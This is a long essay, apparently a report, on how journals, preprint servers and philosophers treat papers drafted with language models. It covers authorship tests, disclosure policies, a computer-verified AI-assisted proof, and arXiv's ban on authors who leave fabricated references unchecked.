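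Weiler admits that the comparison is uncomfortable for professors. One well-known German scholar once listed a book and several articles published under a professor's name alone, to indicate that they were partly the scholar's own work. Weiler says it is still quite common, in Germany and elsewhere, for professors to put their names to articles written largely or entirely by assistants, though the practice is becoming rarer. He mocks the usual defence, that the ideas were the professor's and the assistant only put them into writing. Even where that is true, he thinks both names belong on the article.

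The German association of public law scholars agrees. In the principles that Weiler reprints, it calls publishing another person's text under one's own name dishonest, even with that person's consent. A professor may not have employees draft texts and then publish them as sole author. Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author, while help with research, gathering materials or footnotes is only acknowledged. Rewording someone else's draft does not make a person its author. Under these principles, a professor who signs an assistant's article acts dishonestly even if they understand every line and accept full responsibility for it.

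Under the guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a writer who only drafts the report receives an acknowledgement, not authorship. The scandals in medicine concerned writers and sponsors whose role was hidden from readers. In *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (2008), Joseph Ross and colleagues used court documents from lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx. They found that employees of its maker, Merck, or writing firms it paid, had prepared manuscripts for which the company then recruited academics as authors. The academics had put their reputations behind the papers and could be blamed for them, but readers still mistook work shaped by the company selling the drug for the judgement of independent experts.

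Disclosed use of an LLM is fairly comparable to the use of an acknowledged medical writer. Undisclosed use resembles the ghostwriting scandals less closely. When a doctoral student uses a chatbot to help with her discussion section, nobody is trying to sell a drug, which was the worst feature of those cases. But readers still get a false impression of who analysed the evidence, and this matters in proportion to how much of the analysis the model did.

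Hosseini et al. (2025) used to favour mandatory disclosure but now argue against it in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, partly because they think the credit due to machines for helping researchers is becoming too small to need recognition. That addresses the concern that the helper goes uncredited, but it does little for a reader or a hiring committee who wants to know what the author can do.

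### Credit and plagiarism at *Ethics*

An author can accept all the blame for a paper and still claim too much credit for it. The policy of *Ethics* addresses both blame and credit. It requires authors to take moral and legal responsibility for their assertions, arguments and "the sources that they cite or fail to cite", which is why the editors won't consider a model as a co-author. The rule against authors passing off a model's sentences as their own concerns credit, because the editors understand plagiarism as dishonestly taking credit for work that isn't one's own.

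On this definition, an author does wrong by misleading readers, even if she stole no one's words. The policy includes a sample note for an author who got an objection from a model. Naming the model may not be enough, though, because the objection may come from a philosopher whose work was in its training data. The editors compare this to crediting a colleague for an objection that the colleague had heard from John Rawls. Authors may therefore have to find the original source.

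Readers of Daily Nous asked how far the policy went, and the editor-in-chief, Douglas Portmore, answered several of them in the comments. One asked about giving ChatGPT an awkward sentence, choosing the best of its alternatives and adjusting it. Portmore did not think this was plagiarism, with or without an acknowledgement. He compared it to using a thesaurus or a copy-editor, and thought the words were still the author's own. A commenter who writes English as a second language agreed, because the writer decides which suggestions to adopt. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran said that Claude had written the code for a set of diagrams in one of his papers. Portmore thought the policy asked for a note in that case, since a reader might otherwise assume that Easwaran had produced the diagrams unaided.

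These answers make the policy much milder than its wording. Copying a generated sentence is plagiarism only if it would give readers a false idea of the author's contribution. That standard is sensible, but applying it takes judgement, and Portmore gave his in a comment thread. His distinction between wording and ideas is also disputed. One commenter objected that a reworded sentence can mean something slightly different, so authors should acknowledge even this help. The post that Willison quotes makes the stronger claim that every rewrite changes the meaning. An author meets this objection if she reads the new sentence closely and decides that it says what she thinks, but not if she accepts it because it sounds better.

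Fritz Allhoff raised a different doubt in the same thread. He said scholars often get ideas from conversations they have forgotten, and nobody calls it plagiarism when they fail to trace the source. Portmore replied that an author should still not give the impression that an idea came from her when it didn't. That reply holds for ideas she knows she took from a model, which are the ones the policy covers.

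The policy also confirms that disclosure can hurt an author's chances of publication, as a critic on Leiter Reports feared. The editors say they value an author's own ideas more, and that content from elsewhere may, other things being equal, make a paper less publishable.

### Weighing contributions at the *European Journal of International Law*

*EJIL* adopted its first policy on generative AI in July 2026. The policy relies on intellectual work more openly than any rule discussed so far. It starts from the principle that AI may complement human intelligence in scholarship but should not replace it. A submission must contain a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' contribution must "clearly outweigh" the AI's. A paper does not meet the policy if the AI's part would have earned a human co-authorship.

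The co-authorship clause is stricter than the word "outweigh" suggests. If an author does four-fifths of the work on an article and a model does the rest, including one of the article's three main arguments, the author's contribution outweighs the model's. But the article still fails the clause, because a colleague who had supplied that argument would expect to be a co-author.

The editors, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel, defend the test by analogy with authorship among humans, and authors are to interpret it by the best practice of legal academics. Weiler had proposed almost the same test for assistants in 2024, when he suggested asking whether the same help from a colleague would create an expectation of co-authorship. He wrote that some members of the boards thought a journal should publish good scholarship even if AI had written most of it, while others considered that plagiarism. He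 added that law journals reject many good articles and that appointments depend on publishing in them, so accepting an AI-written article could take a place from a human author. Nouwen and Waibel do not oppose all software and, according to the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, introduced their editorial as the work of human beings who used a grammar checker on their second-language English.

Akira Kato criticised the test on the same blog in November, in *Generating the New World* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Kato doubts that existing practice is clear enough to borrow, since scholars already disagree about whether a given assistant deserved co-authorship or only thanks. Even collecting literature requires judging what is relevant, so it is not obviously clerical. Weiler himself advises professors to discuss co-authorship with their assistants at the start, which Kato takes as a sign that an outsider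 to the research can't easily settle it afterwards. Kato also finds the analogy with humans fragile, and sees a hint of this in the policy's use of the word "intellectual" for the authors' contribution but not for the AI's. On this view, an unclear test combined with mandatory disclosure and severe sanctions could discourage scholars from changing how they work, especially if other journals copy a prominent journal's policy.

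Not everyone who writes for the blog agrees. Niccolò Ridi, whose post deals mainly with enforcement, called the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow".

Kato is right that the line is vague, but this is a bigger problem for editors than for authors. An author knows what she asked the model for and what she kept, so she can judge fairly well whether she has done enough herself by asking whether a colleague who did the same would expect to be named. An editor has to reconstruct the collaboration from a disclosure statement, and an author who faces a heavy sanction on that basis has good reason to complain. The test therefore works better as advice to authors than as grounds for punishing them.

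The analogy also leads to different answers in different fields. The table applies four standards to three kinds of help. The entries for the two journals are interpretations of their policies, since neither has published decisions on cases.

| Help given | ICMJE, human writer | German public lawyers, human assistant | *Ethics*, LLM | *EJIL*, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the author's draft | Acknowledgement | Author of the draft remains its author | Allowed, without a note on Portmore's reading | Passes |
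| Suggesting an objection that the author uses | Acknowledgement | Co-authorship if the contribution is substantial | Needs a note, and the original source where there is one | Passes unless a colleague would expect co-authorship |
| Drafting the article from the author's thesis | Acknowledgement, if the writer did nothing else | Co-authorship | Needs disclosure; editors may value the paper less or refuse it as AI-authored | Probably fails |

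Goldstein's article, for which he supplied the thesis and Claude wrote most of the text, belongs in the last row. A medical journal that treated Claude like a professional writer could accept his acknowledgement as sufficient, but *EJIL* would probably have to refuse the paper. Van Oosterum's principle also depends on local custom, since hospitals and German law faculties differ in what one may ask of a human helper.

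International relations scholars have taken a position closer to the lawyers'. In IA over AI (2026), where "IA" stands for intellectual authorship, more than 30 of the field's journals commit to valuing "human intellectual labour over artificial intelligence". Each journal still has its own policy, so the statement does not settle how much labour is enough.

### A proof that no one can read through

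Some results now rest on text that no author, however diligent, can explain line by line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). He guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

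The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long. Reading it at five seconds a line, which is too fast to understand it, would take about 23,600 hours, or nearly twelve years of full-time work. But a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean. A fairly small program, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

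People still have to check that the statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions behind it are the usual ones, and that the proof adds no extra assumption, because the kernel can't. The statement is only a few lines long, and mathematicians can read it. An author of such a proof can take responsibility for the statement in every sense, and for having the proof checked properly. She can't explain each step, but she can explain why everyone should believe the conclusion, which is nearly as good for this purpose. Her care or honesty hardly affects whether the proof is right.

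Mathematicians had faced a milder version of this problem before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, that relied on long computer calculations. After several years, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not check every calculation. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to put the whole proof into a form that a computer could verify. Computer verification gives a journal much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the author's word or on how much a referee can check.

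Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as check it. Five days after Alpöge's release, a 76,000-line version appeared. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed it too. At the same five seconds a line, a person could read this version in about 106 hours, so a few specialists can realistically hope to work out why the proof succeeds.

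### Fields with and without an outside check

The Lean check works because mathematicians can state the claim exactly, a computer can easily test the argument, and the test does not depend on who wrote it. Few fields meet all three conditions.

Crystallographers can check part of a paper by running the proposed crystal structure through checkCIF, a program that looks for inconsistencies in the data, although a consistent structure can still be wrong. Researchers who write software can supply tests, which cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. When authors share their data and code, anyone can rerun the analysis and compare the numbers, which would catch an invented percentage but not a badly chosen question. Even if the results of all 28 papers that linked a single factor to depression in the NHANES survey were reproduced exactly, many of the links would still be false.

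Checking a clinical trial from outside means running another one, which costs about as much as the first. An independent statistician can recompute the results from the patients' records but can't tell whether the nurses recorded the data correctly, so a journal depends on people who were present and can say what happened. An LLM can write the methods section well enough, but only the researchers know whether it describes what they did.

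In law, history and philosophy, readers can check quotations and references, but no procedure tests an interpretation. The argument itself is the result, and readers judge it by thinking it through and asking the author about its weak points. An author who can't explain the argument has no other evidence for it, so being able to explain the text is a more important part of taking responsibility for it in these fields than in mathematics.

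Martin Peterson asked Portmore to suppose that an urgent moral problem could be solved only by an argument too complex for any human to grasp in full, that an AI had checked the argument's validity, and that the philosopher listed the AI as a co-author. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish the paper. Leaving the AI off the byline would remove that obstacle but leave a harder one. A valid argument guarantees a true conclusion only if its premises are true, and no program can check a moral premise the way Lean checks a step. Someone who rejected the conclusion would want to know which premise to give up, and what else she would have to give up with it. The philosopher could not tell her, because he had not followed the argument either.

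## Does it matter who wrote a paper if its content is correct?

Some philosophers think a journal should reject an article that a model drafted, even if the argument is sound and the author can explain and defend every line. Their reasons concern what readers learn from knowing that a person chose the words, and what philosophy is for.

### Evidence about evidence

In July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, explained why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and argued that journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes much of his argument. In his view, a reader with unlimited time and expertise would simply weigh the evidence in an article, but real readers have to decide which articles to open, how far to trust the details, and how freely to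 let an author's habits of thought shape their own. They therefore need evidence about how good an article's evidence is, such as the journal's name or the author's reputation. Schwitzgebel calls this meta-evidence.

Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's choice of words is also meta-evidence. In his view, human experts think better than language models and in different ways, and their wording reflects sensitivities they may not know they have. Suppose an ethicist writes that a promise "counts against" leaving, where a model would have written that it "forbids" leaving. She may have avoided a mistake without noticing. He holds that knowing an expert composed a text gives readers more reason to think about it than they would have if a model had produced exactly the same words.

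Schwitzgebel thinks that even when an author reads a model's draft carefully and agrees with all of it, agreeing is much more passive than composing. A reader easily lets an approximate word stand where a writer would have to look for the right one. The author also can't check the draft against everything that would have shaped her own wording, because she doesn't know all of those influences.

His last premise is that supplying meta-evidence is an increasingly large part of journals' function. Readers of an article in *Ethics*, for example, know that several experts have judged it by demanding standards. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written philosophy, although he does not oppose every use of LLMs in philosophical writing.

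The premises don't fully support the conclusion. They give a reader who knows nothing else about two articles a reason to prefer the one an expert wrote, but an editor with two referees' reports has much more information.

### What a journal's acceptance adds

Dale Miller made a similar objection in the comments on Daily Nous. When he finds an unpublished paper online, it helps him to know that a competent philosopher wrote it. But he considers publication in *Ethics* such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it then matters much less who wrote it.

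How much importance it loses depends on how well the journal selects. Suppose that 30 percent of human-written submissions are worth reading and 10 percent of AI-written ones. If a journal accepts a share *A* of the worthwhile papers and a share *B* of the rest, then

odds that an accepted paper is worthwhile = odds before review × *A*/*B*

To use invented figures, a strict journal might accept 60 percent of the worthwhile papers and 1 percent of the rest, while a lenient one might accept 80 percent and 10 percent.

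| Papers | Human-written, worth reading | AI-written, worth reading | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Accepted by the lenient journal | 77% | 47% | 30 points |
| Accepted by the strict journal | 96% | 87% | 9 points |

Miller is right about the strict journal, but review widens the gap at the lenient one. The example also assumes that referees judge both kinds of paper equally well. If the strict journal's referees accepted 5 percent of the worthless AI-written papers because the prose was fluent, the 87 percent would fall to 57.

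A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied to Miller that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in some top journals. The commenter argued that an author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any referee, so her judgement still counts for something after publication. The commenter would much rather read a paper by a respected philosopher than a random one from the same journal. Miller agreed, but said this compares a philosopher he knows with one he doesn't. He wasn't sure how much he would prefer a random paper by an unknown human to a random one by an AI.

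Miller's rejoinder matters because a ban on AI-written text exempts unknown human authors as well as respected ones. The logician's argument gives journals a reason to print authors' names, which they already do, and to tell readers about AI use. It would justify a ban only if AI-written papers were clearly worse than those by unknown humans. Mostly AI-written manuscripts did fare much worse at *Organization Science*, but the editors apparently made those decisions without knowing which manuscripts a model had written.

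Some referees think this is how it should work. In another Daily Nous discussion, Graham Harman, like Daniel Greco, wrote that the papers he suspects are AI-written usually have faults that would get a human's paper rejected too. In one recent article, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, reports that within two months he received three papers to review that he judged largely or substantially AI-generated, none with a full disclosure. The editors told him they would do nothing about the disclosures, but he could raise his concerns in a critical review.

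Judging papers on their merits does not solve every problem that AI-written text creates for readers. One commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument had always assumed that a difficult passage would make sense after enough work, but no longer felt sure of this with passages written by Claude. If about 12 percent of this year's published philosophy involves AI, as Noichl estimated, readers have a little less reason to persevere with any hard passage, including one that a careful human wrote. This harm to human authors is a better reason for a rule than the quality of any single AI-written paper.

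Schwitzgebel's argument also holds only as long as human experts think better than LLMs, as he claims they do. Downes (2026), in *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag*, quotes a post on the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg's website, according to which AI with a little human guidance can produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95 percent of what philosophers publish. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research and welcomes this. If models came to choose words better than most experts, Schwitzgebel's reasoning would lead busy readers to prefer AI-written papers.

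### A rule without a public check

Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but objects to requiring it for publication. Norms against plagiarism work because an accuser can trace the source, but generated text has no such source. Without a public way to verify authorship, he argues, editors must rely on pledges and on their sense of whether the prose sounds human. An author then needs either a reputation that makes editors believe her or a style that a particular group recognises as human, a "private handshake". Either way, peer review loses even the appearance of anonymity.

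PhilSci-Archive, which hosts philosophy of science papers before publication, has started to screen submissions by who wrote them. Junk submissions rose sharply after LLMs became widely available, and since June 2026 the archive has accepted papers only from certain categories of people, including current and former faculty members and postdocs. The archive doesn't referee papers, so it has fewer ways than a journal to sort them. But independent scholars outside those categories can no longer post there, however good their work is.

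Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, replied to Alshanetsky that editors can give authors the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases and still reject the clear ones, and that a published rule will discourage some people from submitting. This approach is sensible, but it mostly catches careless authors. A journal could now do better by announcing that it runs every anonymous manuscript through a detector that very rarely flags human text, such as Pangram, so that a professor and an unknown student face the same test. By forbidding detectors, the *BJPS* leaves its editors in the situation Alshanetsky fears.

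### Philosophy by persons, for persons

The *BJPS* editors also have a reason for their ban that would still apply however much the models improved. They see philosophy as conducted "by persons, for persons", with the aim of cultivating understanding as well as finding truths. A reader can gain understanding from a good article whoever wrote it, so "for persons" doesn't count against AI-written papers. This argument for the ban therefore depends on "by persons", the idea that the author's own understanding is part of what a journal should publish.

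Several writers argue that it matters who wrote a paper even if its content is correct. Inframethodology (2026), a blog about academic writing, argues that composing paragraphs which state, support and defend a claim prepares a scholar's thinking for correction by her peers, so it matters who generated the words "even when the claims made are perfectly true". Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) distinguishes texts that people want for their own sake, perhaps user manuals, from those that are a means to something else. A writer on Leiter Reports (2026) compares philosophy to literature, as an expression of a particular person's history, outlook and voice. Seth Lazar, who edits a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, takes a related view, writing that the series treats philosophical progress as more than "the accumulation of true claims" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *New*).

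These are good reasons for philosophers to write their own papers. They are weaker reasons for a journal to refuse AI-written ones, because a philosopher who learns by writing still learns if the same issue contains an article by Claude. But Lazar's reason for the ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, as reported by Daily Nous, was that journals also identify talented researchers, and this makes the other reasons stronger. If an AI-written article helps someone get a job as much as one she wrote herself, young philosophers will have less reason to do the slow work they learn from.

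The Weisberg post argues that if LLMs destroyed the journal system, philosophers would be freer and would lose only "a few weak heuristics" for judging CVs quickly. But hiring committees would still have to choose among hundreds of applicants. Without publications to judge by, they would probably rely more on the prestige of applicants' supervisors and universities, which would hurt the applicants whom anonymous review helps most.

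### Publishing an excellent paper whoever wrote it

The best-developed case on the other side is *Publishing Robots*, a draft by the philosophers Eva, Hadsell and Huitt. They argue that journals should strongly consider publishing an AI-written philosophy paper if it is excellent, meaning original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. By "strongly consider" they mean that journals should judge mainly the work and not its authorship, though some journals could remain human-only, as some now publish only undergraduates.

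Eva and colleagues argue from the purpose of journals, which they take to be spreading excellent philosophy. In one case, Bob finds that he has written an excellent article in his sleep and explains this in his cover letter. The editors accept the article before they read the letter. Eva and colleagues expect most readers to agree that the editors should still publish it. In another case, editors learn that an article they have accepted will transform an undergraduate's career prospects. Eva and colleagues think the editors should not count this for or against her, so identifying talent is the job of hiring committees, not editors.

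The undergraduate's case proves less than it seems to. An examiner also ignores how a mark will affect the candidate's career, yet examinations exist to identify able candidates, and the examiner would void a script that somebody else had written. Bob's case differs from the one that worries editors because nobody can decide to write articles in their sleep. If people could, and did so by the thousand, editors might reasonably want a rule.

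Eva and colleagues foresee a flood of this kind and propose what they call the Sponsorship Model. At least one person must sponsor each AI-written paper. In their example, two logicians, Laura and Bill, have an AI survey a large literature in an original way. They review the manuscript and check the citations as they would for their own work, then submit it openly as an AI paper and vouch for its quality. The byline might name the model "via Laura and Bill". Eva and colleagues also want to limit numbers, and suggest four possible rules:

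- a journal reviews only a fixed number of AI papers a year;
- each philosopher may sponsor only one a year;
- every AI paper needs at least three sponsors;
- a sponsor may not submit her own work to the same journal for a year.

Only a fixed number of sponsored papers per journal would reliably protect referees. Even if 3,000 philosophers each sponsored only one paper a year, they would overwhelm the few leading journals if they all tried those first. The year's wait is more interesting because it makes a sponsor give up something she values, which restores some of the sacrifice that writing a paper used to require. But every version depends on sponsors admitting that a model wrote the paper. An author who hides this avoids the limit, the wait and any prejudice, so sponsorship needs detection about as much as a ban does.

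Eva and colleagues want journals to publish AI papers because these would help people philosophise. A model could, for instance, detect that two groups of authors are talking past each other, or analyse a literature too large for one person to read. But they do not want AI referees to judge AI papers without people, because they fear that AI philosophy would drift away from anything humans care about. So they agree with the *BJPS* editors that philosophy is for persons, and disagree only about whether it must also be by persons. In their draft, they expected that AI would not write publishable full-length papers soon. Goldstein's article, which he directed and Claude mostly wrote, has since appeared in a leading journal.

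They also suggest that journals could avoid losing referees who object to AI by not telling them which papers a model wrote. The Marc Sanders Foundation will try something similar with a one-time prize in 2027. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* that it will run alongside the foundation's usual philosophy of mind prize and will allow, but not require, AI help. Authors must remove any remark that would reveal whether they used a model, so the judges will base their decision only on the essay.

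### Showing how the paper came about

Michele Loi, an ethicist at the University of Milan, wants readers to have much more than the essay. In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, Loi (2026) accepts that referees need only examine the argument if ethics aims at moral truth and philosophers agree on how to evaluate arguments. But philosophers disagree about whether ethics has that aim. Expressivists hold that moral claims do not report facts, and on their view it matters how someone formed and tested their commitments. A tradition that runs from Socrates through Kierkegaard and Nietzsche also ties philosophy to the person doing it. A journal that judges only the finished argument therefore takes a side in this dispute without defending it.

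Loi proposes that authors publish a record that lets readers from every school of thought judge by their own standards. The record should show where the author exercised judgement, how the ideas developed, and whether the author understood and endorsed the result. It consists of a short declaration, an index, the author's case that the record is adequate, logs of each substantive revision, and the guidance that constrained the drafting. Referees would assess the record separately from the paper. Loi asks for a record only for complex work, since the argument alone may be enough for a simple piece of applied ethics.

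Loi thinks ordinary disclosure formats suit philosophy badly. Philosophy papers have no methods section, so an author who adds one to report her AI use makes her paper look odd and suffers an extra penalty for honesty. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* uses a neater format, a declaration before the references in which authors report no, limited or substantial use.

Loi wrote the paper with several Claude models and GPT-5 and applied the scheme to it. In the conclusion, Loi admits endorsing a reading of Sartre without the specialist knowledge needed to settle a scholar's challenge to it. This is the passive agreement that Schwitzgebel worries about, and a typical disclosure about "improving readability" would have hidden it.

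However, the scheme takes a lot of work. Loi concedes that an author cannot put together a coherent account afterwards and needs a model to write it up after each session. A model could also invent the whole record. Loi replies that readers from different traditions look for different things, so no forgery would satisfy all of them. That seems optimistic, because a model that can invent revision logs can also invent early notes and second thoughts. Readers too busy to read every paper will not read the archives behind them either. The record would mostly help an editor with a particular doubt, who could ask for it without requiring every author to publish one.

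### Where readers can check more than the prose

Knowing who wrote a paper helps readers most when they can't easily check it, but mathematicians can easily check a formal proof. In the July discussion, Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Four months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof, and readers could accept it without trusting either of them.

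Even in mathematics, a correct paper may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran described a conversation with someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI, who had generated about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to solve open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, and many of the others were too badly written. An editor can see that a paper is badly written without knowing who wrote it.

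Patrick Lin objected that philosophy differs from mathematics because experts can't check most philosophical claims in a way that produces agreement. Braham answered that they can check some claims, such as the claim that a theory collapses into the one it was designed to avoid. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore weaker for papers in logic or decision theory, where Eva and colleagues also expect AI to be especially useful.

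In an experimental paper, the prose describes evidence that exists outside it. Loi points out that scientists report their methods so that others can follow how a procedure led to a result, whereas a philosopher's evidence is the argument, which is already on the page. A chemist's wording therefore reveals little about whether her measurements are right. Referees learn more from the spectra and the raw data, which would be just as informative if a model had written the description.

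Wording matters more in work that involves interpretation. In April, the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS, 2026) advised authors not to have AI draft the manuscript or substantial parts of it, such as the literature review, the theoretical framework or the interpretation of results. In August, after months of discussion with other editors and its publisher, the journal revised its policy to put transparency and accountability first (AJPS, 2026). Schwitzgebel's argument applies almost as well to medical review articles as to philosophy, because readers of a review depend on the author's sense of which studies matter and how strongly to state a conclusion.

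The argument of *Publishing Robots* is much weaker for experimental science. Eva and colleagues answer the objection that journals should not give a platform to unreliable authors by arguing that readers of a philosophy article can judge its argument for themselves, while viewers of a news report have to trust the reporter. But readers of a clinical trial have to take someone's word that the patients received the drug. A sponsor who had only read a model's report could vouch for its reasoning but not for its data. To vouch for the data, she would need to have run or supervised the trial, which would make her an ordinary author who had a model write up her results.

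The *BJPS* editors' reason is also hard to extend to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a correct trial result helps patients even if a model wrote every sentence of the report. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* nevertheless tries to extend a similar reason to science. It argues that good discoveries will circulate anyway, so the main purpose of publishing them is to expose them to the criticism of qualified peers. This gives scientists a reason to describe their work clearly and be able to answer questions about it, but a researcher who drafts in Portuguese and has a model translate can do both. An experiment could test whether scientists who write their own paragraphs also answer criticism better.

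The concern at *Philosophy & Public Affairs* about identifying talent also applies to scientists, who compete for jobs with their publications too. But a philosophy department wants someone who can construct and express an argument, and an article is a direct sample of that skill. A hospital that needs someone to run trials learns much less from a paper's prose, which a professional writer might have drafted even long before ChatGPT existed.

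## Which checks and penalties could make author responsibility work?

Authors can take responsibility for text that a model drafted only if they have checked it, and most journals trust them to do so. In 2026, some preprint servers and journals added their own checks and heavier penalties for authors who don't check their text. The servers have adopted the strictest measures, perhaps because they post papers without peer review and their moderators are the first to see unchecked ones.

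### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv, the largest preprint server, lets authors use language models as long as they report any significant use. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for careless use. Dietterich (2026) wrote on X that each author who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model produced, arXiv bans them for a year. After that, they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted.

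According to the technology news site 404 Media, Dietterich's examples of such evidence were fabricated references and a chatbot's comments to the author. In one, the chatbot offers to change a summary it has just written. In another, it tells the author that the numbers in a table are only illustrative and should be replaced with the real ones from her experiments. If that note is still there when she submits the paper, the table contains invented data and apparently none of the authors read the page.

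Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) that an algorithm picks out suspect papers and that readers can file complaints about papers arXiv has already posted. Dietterich calls the rule "one-strike", but Analytics Insight reports that moderators have to act before arXiv applies it. Under arXiv's general conduct procedure, a committee drawn from its staff, leaders and advisers decides whether an author has broken the rules. The procedure does not guarantee an appeal, because staff time is limited, but Dietterich told *Nature* that moderators will consider appeals against the one-strike penalty.

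Sigurðsson describes milder consequences after the ban than Dietterich announced. After a year, an author can ask to return. Depending on the reason for the ban, arXiv may ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts all restrictions after three such papers. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) calls this a kind of "probation" and supports it. The requirement takes arXiv little work because outside referees check the papers, but it gives journals more to review.

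Moderators can apply the rule without deciding who wrote the text. According to The Next Web, researchers may still use models for drafting, editing and analysis. A moderator only has to show that a cited work does not exist or that a chatbot's note remains in the manuscript. The author can check the same evidence, and can refute a charge of citing a nonexistent work by producing it.

References that combine fragments of real publications are harder to judge. Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations in a *Nature* feature. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year could come from a chatbot or from a person's error with a citation manager. A moderator could reasonably ask whether anyone can tell which work the author meant. If so, the reference is probably a mistake and does not meet the "incontrovertible" standard.

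### Objections to the ban

Research integrity specialists mostly approved of the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin said that research has many rules and few ways to enforce them, and that this one would mainly affect paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University said that authors are likely to post thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the risk of a penalty would be too small to make authors check their references.

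If arXiv finds 3,000 such manuscripts a year and each takes two hours, including any appeal, the work would take 6,000 hours a year, or more than three people working full time. arXiv could handle this if it hired staff for the purpose, but probably not if it relied on the volunteers who already moderate new papers.

The ban also falls on co-authors. Suppose a statistician joins ten papers a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a fabricated reference that a colleague pasted in. If arXiv caught every one, she would have nearly a 10 percent chance of a ban each year. She can lower that risk by running the reference list through a checking program before she approves a draft, as the rule's supporters want, but she can't check a chemist's measurements as easily.

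arXiv has had to make exceptions to joint responsibility. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it applies only to people who agreed to be listed, since some authors add names without asking, and arXiv generally refers such cases to the institutions concerned. If someone in a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv leaves the main sanction to the collaboration. It then watches the person who posted the paper more closely and may suspend them too. This is sensible, because banning 3,000 physicists for one person's carelessness would be absurd, but it leaves a doctoral student with one co-author more exposed than a member of a large team.

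Some scholars think a one-year ban is too harsh for a first offence. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a vocal minority who want to write research with AI without answering for anything it invents. Few editors could accept that, because nobody would be responsible for the invented parts. The complaint about harshness is stronger. Richardson notes that in computer science a paper on arXiv can itself raise a researcher's status, so a year's absence could hurt someone looking for a job. One fabricated reference among forty can also bring the same penalty as a table of invented results. arXiv's general rules already include written warnings and closer monitoring of an account, which would suit a single bad reference better.

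The rule catches only careless authors, since anyone can delete a chatbot's note. Dietterich answered in *Nature* that authors who miss such simple things may well have left other things unchecked. He is right that an invented reference is a warning about the rest of the paper, but the warning becomes less useful once authors know about it. An author who runs a reference checker and searches for leftover comments will pass, even if she has not compared any claim with her data. Sigurðsson expects any screening tool to be useful only briefly, because models change and authors react to what arXiv does.

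Banned authors can also publish elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, founder of Reviewer3, which sells AI-assisted peer review, told *Nature* that banned researchers will still do research and publish it on other platforms. Dietterich replied that platforms need to work together, and that arXiv shouldn't post irresponsible work just because other sites will.

Little public information exists about the ban. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Shanghai news site, relayed a *Nature* report from October that arXiv had banned a batch of authors in May over hallucinated references, but it did not give the number of authors. Yearly counts of bans and successful appeals would let authors judge how likely the penalty is and show whether moderators make many mistakes.

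### Checking references before review

Software can look for fabricated references before a paper reaches referees. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes programs that work much like the software in Topaz's audit, but look up several kinds of identifier, including the DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and search by title if a reference has no identifier. These programs immediately flag a chatbot's invented title attached to a real paper's DOI, but they may also flag a real but obscure book that has no DOI.

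Programs that match titles have to allow some differences, because a paper's title may have changed since its preprint. A strict program flags such papers as missing, while a lenient one may accept a "Frankenstein" reference as a close match.

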